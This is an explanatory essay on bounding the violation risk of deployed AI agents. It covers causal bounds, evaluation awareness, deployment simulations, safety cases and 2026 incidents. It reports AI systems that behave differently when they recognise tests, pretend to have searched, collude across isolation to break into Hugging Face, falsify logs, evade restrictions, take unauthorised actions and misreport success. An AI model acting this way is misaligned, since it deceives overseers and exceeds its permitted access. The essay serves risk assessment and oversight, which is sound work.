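| Share who get better | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

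The two models are identical without the drug, so both fit all the existing data. With the drug, a system with model A would choose treatment 1, and one with model B would choose treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at 1. They differ over types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen those patients with Z at 1.

To find the lowest possible Δ, the observer assumes that treatment 1 fails all three of those types and treatment 0 helps them all. Treatment 1 then helps only types 1 and 4, which make up 40% of patients, while treatment 0 helps the three types and type 4, which make up 80%. Subtracting treatment 0's rate from treatment 1's gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. To find the highest possible Δ, the observer assumes the reverse. Treatment 1 then helps everyone and treatment 0 helps only type 4, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

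Both figures are below zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The system's expected utility for treatment 1 could be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower to 80 points higher than for treatment 0. With no data, the range would be from 100 points lower to 100 points higher. These figures are differences in expected utility, so −0.4 does not mean a 40% chance of choosing treatment 0.

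### How familiar the new condition has to be

The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when the observer knows what the intervention will be. Let s be the share of training cases that had both the new condition and whatever the agent can see when it decides. Let r be the share that lacked the new condition, and let u(a) and u(b) be the average utilities that followed each decision in the s cases. If the decision itself doesn't affect s or r, the theorem simplifies to this condition for ruling out b:

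s × [u(a) − u(b)] > r

In familiar cases, a's known advantage has to outweigh the worst that could happen in all the unfamiliar ones. In the medical example, s is 0.4, r is 0.6, and the average utilities are 1 for treatment 1 and 0.5 for treatment 0. The left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, which leaves the same shortfall of 0.4 as before. If 70% of the training patients had had Z at 1, with the same success rates, the left side would be 0.35 and the right side 0.3, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

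Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the left side can't exceed s, so the observer can't rule out anything unless the new condition held in more than half of the training cases. If the directory was down in 1% of the records agent's training tasks, the observer can't rule out a leak when engineers tell the agent they are switching the directory off, however well those tasks went.

That result allows for every model that fits the data, including very strange ones. Someone who knows how the environment works can exclude many of these models. If no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, and the system knows this, the training patients with Z at 1 are a fair guide to everyone on the drug. Treatment 1 would then help 100% of patients and treatment 0 would help 50%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker version of this knowledge also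 tightens the bound. Engineers often have this kind of knowledge about software they built, such as which programs read the staff directory.

### Several training environments and unknown changes

Training in more than one environment can also help. To compare two decisions, the observer can take the lower limit on the first decision's utility from one environment and the upper limit on the second's from another, choosing whichever pair gives the tightest result.

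Suppose the company will switch on two settings in its mail system, and each was on in 70% of training tasks, independently of the other. Both were on in only 49% of tasks, so the observer can't rule out any decision. Now suppose the agent also trained in an environment where engineers kept the first setting on. The second was on in 70% of that environment's tasks, so both were on in 70% of them. The observer can then rule out any decision whose average utility in the tasks with both settings on was more than 0.43 below that of an alternative.

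If the agent knows only that something about Z will change, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much data they have. The lowest possible Δ is −1 for every pair. Even data on familiar patients no longer helps, because someone whose blood pressure used to be 1 might now have a blood pressure of 0, and nobody has seen how that person would respond.

Partial information about the new environment makes the system more predictable. In another version of the example, the system moves to older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training. The observer and the system know these percentages but not why they differ. Among patients with Z = 1, the lower limits on the two gaps are −0.55 and −1. These limits may be loose, so the system could be more predictable than the limits imply.

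### Slightly wrong models and proxy goals

A real agent's model of its training environment won't be exact, and training may have given the agent a goal its developers didn't intend. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the blood-pressure example, accounting for each problem separately.

| Assumption | Lowest value of treatment 1 minus treatment 0 | Lowest value of treatment 0 minus treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
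| Exact model and intended goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Model within a total variation distance of 0.1 from the truth | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Proxy goal that agrees with at least 90% of good results | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No known link between the proxy and the intended goal | −1 | −1 |

The second row comes from trying random models within the permitted distance, which tends to miss the worst one. If each treatment's probabilities can be wrong by the full 0.1 in the least favourable way, the figures are −0.6 and −0.9.

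A proxy goal is something that usually accompanied the intended goal in training. For example, a records agent rewarded in training for satisfying a grader might have learned to please graders rather than to protect customers. The two goals could lead to the same choices in every training task but different choices when no grader is present.

In the medical version, the system has its own idea of what counts as recovery. Whenever a patient really recovers, the system agrees with probability at least α. The lower limit on a treatment's advantage over the other is then:

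α × P(Z = 1 and the patient recovers) − 1

P is the share of all training patients on that treatment who had Z = 1 and recovered. With α = 0.9, this gives 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for treatment 1 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for treatment 0. Even if α were 1, the figure for treatment 1 would be −0.6 rather than −0.4, because nothing limits how often the system counts a failed treatment as a success.

The looser figures make no practical difference here, since the observer already couldn't rule out either treatment. They would matter if the original minimum were just above zero, because after a small allowance for error the observer might no longer be able to rule out a forbidden action.

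It is even harder to predict whether a system will follow rules against causing harm. Suppose treatment 1 helps 60% of patients and treatment 0 helps 40%. From these rates alone, we can't tell whether the system believes that treatment 1 harms no one or that it harms up to 40% of patients, who would have recovered with treatment 0. Both beliefs fit the same behaviour, even in the training environment.

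### How well language-model agents fit the theory

There is evidence that language models learn something like a model of the world. Bellot and colleagues cite one that learned from descriptions of Othello moves, formed an internal representation of the board, and used it to predict legal moves in positions it had never seen. They also cite a proof that an agent must, in the limit, act according to a causal model if it does well across enough different environments.

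It is much less clear that a language-model agent acts on one consistent model. As earlier sections showed, leading models give slightly inconsistent probabilities, and a harmless change of wording can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. The theory can allow for an agent that overlooks small differences in utility by requiring Δ to exceed some margin instead of zero. But it still treats an excluded decision as one the agent never makes. A language model's output is partly random, so exclusion can only mean that the model rarely makes that decision, and the records agent needs a rate of one in 100 million.

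The observer also needs data on what follows every decision, including bad ones. A careful records agent almost never mails a file to a stranger, so its history contains very little data on what happens when it does. The theory leaves out feedback, so its bounds may be unreliable for an agent that works for months among people who adapt to it.

A developer may train a model never to take certain actions, whatever their expected utility. The theory does not account for such prohibitions, so the agent could be easier to predict than the bounds suggest. An observer could also ask the agent what it would do, though Bellot and colleagues warn that its answer may not match its behaviour.

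The exact bounds therefore shouldn't be applied to a chatbot, but the negative result is more useful. If an observer with unlimited data can't determine what a perfectly consistent agent will do, they can't determine what a less consistent one will do either, unless they know more about how it works.

### When the agent can tell a test from real use

Even a perfect copy of the working environment differs from it in one respect: the copy is a test. If the agent can tell, its behaviour in tests need not match its behaviour in use. Let v(test) be its violation rate on tasks it takes for tests, and v(real) its rate on tasks it takes for real work. For an agent that always judges correctly:

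rate in tests = v(test)
rate in use = v(real)

When none of the environments a system meets in use were tested, a perfect test record is compatible with any violation rate in use from 0 to 100%, and more tests of the same kind don't narrow that range.

Tests are more informative if the agent sometimes mistakes them for real work. Suppose it recognises a share a of the tests and wrongly takes a share b of real tasks for tests. If the tasks are otherwise alike, and v(test) and v(real) are the same in both settings:

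rate in tests = a × v(test) + (1 − a) × v(real)
rate in use = b × v(test) + (1 − b) × v(real)

The rate in use is then at most M times the rate in tests, where M is the larger of b/a and (1 − b)/(1 − a). If the records agent recognised 99% of tests and never mistook real work for a test, M would be 100. Three million clean tests would then support an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the rate in use, because the agent would have mistaken just 30,000 of them for real work.

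### How often models recognise tests

Researchers often measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it the record of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 benchmark by Needham and others found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' tasks.

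Li and colleagues tested 12 more recent models on 746 records and found scores between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. These scores depend on how researchers run the test. Conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge, and a set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Asking a model directly should also give an upper limit on recognition, if the model answers honestly, because it may never consider the question unless asked.

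Models can also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations could separate the two. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Li and colleagues. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

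The number of times a model writes about being tested is only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it may recognise one without writing about it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests or may write about them less often.

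### How recognition changes conduct

If a model recognises that it is being tested, this distorts the measured violation rate only if it changes what the model does. The model might break its rules less often because it thinks someone is watching, or more often because it believes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in similar decisions in real use, during long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have expected too many failures in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring changed its results substantially. A false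 description of what was being measured moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

A small experiment on one of Anthropic's latest models found a large effect in the other direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which the author calls very tentative, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. For Fable 5.2, a test that included this line would have underestimated the cheating rate without it by a factor of about five. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the stated objective matters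 most.

Anthropic's researchers inspected the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to something concrete that the model did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, nobody can correct a measured violation rate for the effect.

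### Tests built from real usage

One remedy is to build tests from real work, so that they show few signs of being tests. OpenAI's deployment simulations, described earlier, do this with past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations by origin, labelled 98.9% to 100% of ordinary tests as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled seem to have come from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

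Putting these percentages into the formula for M shows how much the remedy could help. For the ordinary tests that GPT-5.2 recognised least often, M is about 85, and for those it always recognised there is no limit. For the simulated conversations, M is 1.05. This calculation assumes that the model's behaviour depends on the same judgement it gives when asked, and that assumption may be wrong.

The researchers also checked whether the simulations predicted how often models would misbehave after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the rates after release.

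The simulations did well on some measures. They correctly predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7. Across three releases, forecasts and later rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts sound more precise than they are. Because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, forecasts can be several times too high or too low and still rank them in roughly the right order.

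A tougher baseline is to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulations were more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall. Where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between the two models, the simulations came closer in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, but they can't know in advance which they are.

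The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the later rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The method could still have revealed the behaviour before any user discovered it. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulation of that release.

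Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. A third model was then shown a real record and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

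Outside evaluators usually can't run such tests because the conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Public conversations are a weaker substitute. The researchers' forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when they used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and by a factor of 1.75 when they used recent private data.

Outsiders can also study real use instead of a simulation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. That is enough sessions to estimate a rate of 2%, but too few to estimate a rate of one in a million.

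The company using the records agent couldn't rely on OpenAI's figures, because the study left out conversations with file attachments, business accounts and programs that call the models directly, which probably covers most of what the agent does. But the company could replay its own archive in a copy of its systems. If the agent completed a year's 12 million tasks without a violation, the 95% upper limit would be one violation per 4 million tasks, which still allows up to a 22% chance of a violation in a given month. And if the directory has never been switched off, the archive won't include any tasks from a day without it.

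## Combining the results into one estimate and checking it against events

Suppose the company has tested the records agent 300 million times without a violation, and so puts the monthly violation probability at no more than 1%. That bound depends on assumptions, and the company isn't certain of any of them. Let V be a violation during the month, and let A mean that every assumption holds. Then:

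P(V) = P(V | A) × P(A) + P(V | not A) × P(not A)

Neither P(A) nor P(V | not A) can exceed 1, so replacing both with 1 can only make the total larger:

P(V) ≤ P(V | A) + P(not A)

The total risk is at most the risk if the assumptions hold plus the chance that they fail.

Suppose the 1% bound depends on three assumptions: real tasks come from the same mix as the tests, the agent behaves the same way in use as in tests, and the clean result wasn't luck. The company's credence (its degree of belief, written as a probability) is 95% for each. For luck, it uses the tests' confidence level, which isn't strictly a credence but may be the best figure it has. The chance that at least one assumption fails is at most 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%. Adding this to the original 1% gives a bound of 16%. However many tests the agent passes, the other two assumptions keep the bound at 10% or higher.

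The 16% treats a failed assumption as a certain violation, which is usually too harsh. The company can instead estimate how likely a violation would be if each assumption were false. These figures are invented:

| Assumption | Chance it is false | Chance of a violation that month if it is false | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tasks match the test mix | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| The agent behaves as it did in tests | 5% | 60% | 3% |
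| The clean result wasn't luck | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

With the original 1%, the total is 5.1%. Luck adds little because an agent with ten times the permitted rate would almost never get through 300 million clean tests. The agent's conduct outside tests accounts for more than half of the total, so the company would gain most from better evidence about that conduct. But the company has very little to base the 60% on, since nobody has seen the agent behave differently in use. If the company can't defend that figure, it should go back to 16%.

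### Why very small figures are hard to believe

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same equation to scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. That figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

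The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Physicists had put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven in New York would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so if each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being wrong somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a serious gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if it had not survived. After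 correcting for this, they still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion may well have been right despite the gap.

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the background theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculations. In a 1954 nuclear test, the designers left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric. For the records agent, the model might omit a route out of the company's network, or the calculation might be wrong because a script counted crashed tests as clean ones. A one in 1,000 chance of such a script error adds at most 0.1 percentage points to a 1% bound, which hardly matters, but the same chance is a million times larger than a bound of one in a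 billion.

When an estimate is near 50%, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more.

Another objection is that no amount of work could justify a small figure, because any argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument helps a lot. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. It argued that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate, and that any that didn't would probably be unable to lose their electric charge. It added that even if both arguments failed, the long lives of certain stars ruled out a fast-growing black hole. The company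 could likewise combine a proof about the mail filter with a clean test record, but it would gain much less if both relied on the same incomplete list of ways out of the network.

They also apply the argument to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that the method is right raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

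### Putting numbers on assumptions

Many people object that a credence of 95% in an assumption has no objective basis, because nobody has run a thousand companies like this one and counted how often the assumption failed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to draw on either. People who manage risks often have to use rough expert figures, because even doing nothing is a decision. This is a good reason to use rough figures, but it doesn't show that 95% is a better figure than 80%.

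The company can deal with some of this by trying a range of credences. If its credence in each of the three assumptions could be anywhere from 80% to 99%, the simple bound falls from 61% at the low end to 4% at the high end. Even 4% is above its 1% limit, so the company doesn't need to settle on a figure to know that it can't yet claim to meet the limit.

Numbers can also look more exact than they are. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects to a physicist's talk of probabilities below one in 10^40, because the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself. This is a strong objection to reporting the tiny number alone, and a reason to add a term, however rough, for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

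The most practical objection is that whoever picks the credences often wants the system approved. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team estimate the risk and another try to show that it is higher, with repeated rounds of criticism. A company can also compare its past credences with what happened. If it gave 95% to each of 200 assumptions and 40 turned out to be false, readers should treat its next 95% as about 80%. For common assumptions, such as "this test environment has no internet connection", a developer could count how often past environments turned out to have one.

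### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power put all this into a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Waymo uses to approve new releases. For the records agent, a short one might contain:

- a claim, such as "the chance of a violation is at most 5.1% a month with the current model, mail filter and staff directory";
- the evidence, including the 300 million tests and the proof about the filter;
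- the argument that connects this evidence to the claim, with the sum above;
- the assumptions, with a credence and a responsible person for each;
- the changes or events that would make the company withdraw the claim.

Outsiders most need to see the argument, because a company can have many test results that are irrelevant to the environment its customers work in.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on their most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

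OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the company's current practice, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document. OpenAI combines four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet rely on training alone to prevent harm. If one protection fails, the others are supposed to limit the damage, but this depends on the protections not sharing a weakness.

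OpenAI publishes some figures on how quickly it can detect and stop problems, which are useful but don't give the probability of a violation. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On September 20, 2026, its monitors took less than 15 minutes to detect that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot. A person started checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI relies on judgement to decide whether a model can advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the most serious risks. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

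### Risk reports written in words

Anthropic's safety policy requires risk reports that describe what its models can do and assess the overall level of risk they pose. In the first attempt, a practice run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible".

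Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument in much more detail. It divides the risk from misaligned models according to whether Anthropic already knows about the misalignment and whether it appears everywhere or only in certain contexts. For each part, the report considers whether the misalignment exists, how much harm it would do and whether Anthropic would stop the harm in time. This is similar to the calculation for the records agent, but uses words instead of numbers. For example, Anthropic considers unknown, severe misalignment across all contexts "very unlikely". If it did exist, Anthropic considers the resulting catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

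One reader might take those phrases to mean a 1% chance of the misalignment and a 60% chance of stopping the harm, which leaves a 0.4% chance of harm. Another might read them as 10% and 50%, which leaves 5%. Both readings seem reasonable, yet the results differ by a factor of more than 12. Describing the chances in words may avoid the false precision of invented decimals, but readers can't add words up or compare them with a limit.

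Several of the claims also depend on the assumption that the models probably can't misbehave without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic treats the lack of severe misbehaviour in its records as evidence that such misbehaviour is rare, and it relies on noticing attempts in order to stop them. If the models are better at hiding misbehaviour than Anthropic thinks, both arguments are weaker. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

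METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report with very different access to information. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. For the part on AI systems that automate AI research, Anthropic also shared extensive private data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. There is good reason to define more thresholds, because it is easier to agree that risk is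 "low" than to agree on whether a model has crossed a specific threshold.

Here is how the companies state some of their main claims:

| Claim | Form |
|---|---|
| OpenAI can halt a research model's output | Measured: within 35 seconds of the order |
| OpenAI's monitors noticed the September breach | Measured: within 15 minutes |
| Safeguards are good enough for release | Judgement: risks "sufficiently" minimised |
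| Claude has no unknown, severe misalignment across all contexts | Judgement: "very unlikely" that it does |
| Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment | Judgement: "somewhat likely" |

### Comparing forecasts with events

Once the records agent is working, the company can compare its prediction with what happens. If the predicted rate is one violation per 100 million tasks, the company should expect 0.12 violations a year and an 89% chance of a year without any. A year without violations is therefore only weak evidence that the rate is this low, because an agent with five times that rate would still have a 55% chance of one.

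Events that happen more often can test a model sooner. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk model against the smaller, more frequent accidents that it also predicts. If the company's model predicts that the mail filter will block about 100 forbidden messages a month, random variation should leave the count between about 80 and 120 in most months. A count of 160 would show that something in the model was wrong, long before anyone could expect a leak. The check only works for leaks with the same causes as the blocked messages.

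The company should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw its claim. If the rate is one in 100 million, the chance of two or more violations in a year is only 0.7%, so two would be a sensible trigger. A single leak by a route that the safety case had ruled out should also be enough, because it disproves an assumption. Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a section on observations that could change its assessment.

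One violation can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose that at most one of the three assumptions is false, that it stays false from month to month, and that the company would notice any violation. Bayes' rule then gives the new credences:

| Possibility | Credence at the start | Chance of a violation in a month | Credence after a violation in the first month | Credence after 12 clean months |
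|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 85% | 1% | 17% | 94.6% |
| Real tasks don't match the tests | 5% | 20% | 20% | 0.4% |
| The agent behaves differently in use | 5% | 60% | 61% | Almost 0 |
| The clean result was luck | 5% | 2% | 2% | 4.9% |

Before the agent starts work, the chance of a violation in the coming month is about 5%. After one violation, it is 41%, unless the company changes something. After 12 months without a violation, it is 1.1%.

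The company would stop the agent and look for the cause, and what it finds may matter more than the arithmetic. If investigators find that the agent ignored its instructions because it mistook a real task for a test, the company no longer needs a credence for that possibility. If they find a cause that isn't in the table, both the table and the original estimate were incomplete.

### What failed in the incidents of 2026

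In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers disclosed several other cases that summer and autumn, and these cases show what kinds of assumptions fail in practice.

| Incident | What people had assumed about the environment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Agents were isolated from each other and from outside systems, and their tasks were possible |
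| A long-running OpenAI model gets round restrictions during internal use | Tests built for shorter tasks resembled long ones |
| Claude models enter outside systems during four security tests | The simulation had no connection to the internet |
| An OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | The training environment had no route to the internet |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the Hugging Face break-in for METR. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An estimate that treated the agents as independent would have been badly wrong. For example, if each agent had a one in 1,000 chance of joining an attack on its own, we would expect about one of the 1,200 to join. But the agents passed on what they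 learned and recruited others, so the 700 decisions to join are closer to one large event than to 700 separate ones.

Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. A records agent could easily face something similar, such as a customer demanding a file by noon on a day when the only manager who can issue permission codes is on leave. If every test task has a permitted solution, the tests provide no evidence about what the agent does when there isn't one.

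The investigators also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. A company that counts violations from an agent's own logs is assuming that the agent can't alter them. Some activity was also missing from the investigators' data, and there was so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

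OpenAI's tests of the long-running model covered the wrong conditions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, whereas this one kept trying. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence didn't. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows the whole session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after restoring access, but it didn't give the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious evasion.

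In four incidents at Anthropic, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four in all, or about one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, though they are based on almost the same incidents.

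The first figure is the better guide to what these models do when a supposedly isolated security test is connected to the internet. It is a crude estimate of P(V | not A), which developers usually have to guess. The second figure mostly reflects how rarely that situation came up. Neither applies to ordinary customers, because the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking and one outside partner had built all the tests.

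Isolation failures were only part of the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, so repairing the test environment would not have prevented this.

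These cases can't show whether the companies' risk estimates were too low, because "very unlikely" doesn't specify how many incidents to expect. OpenAI's deployment simulations did produce forecasts for chat models that could be checked against later counts, and some of those forecasts were wrong. In three of the four cases in the table, developers wrongly made the common assumption that a test or training environment was isolated, so 95% confidence in isolation now requires specific evidence.

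Public counts of incidents are also too low, probably by a lot. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four cases, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had reached more websites than the company first described. OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and its advisory group settles disagreements. But disclosure is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

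### A checklist for someone else's estimate

- What exactly counts as a violation, over what period or number of tasks, and in which environments?
- Is the figure a best guess or an upper bound, and if it is a bound, at what confidence level?
- How many independent cases support it, and how many of those could have produced a violation?
- Which assumptions does it need, how likely is each to be false, and what would the risk be then?
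- Do several parts of the argument depend on the same assumption?
- What has changed since the tests, including the model, its instructions, its saved notes and its surroundings?
- What share of violations would anyone notice, and could the system alter the record?
- Who outside the organisation has checked the estimate, what did they see, and could the organisation block their findings?
- What observation would make the authors withdraw the figure, and did they name it in advance?
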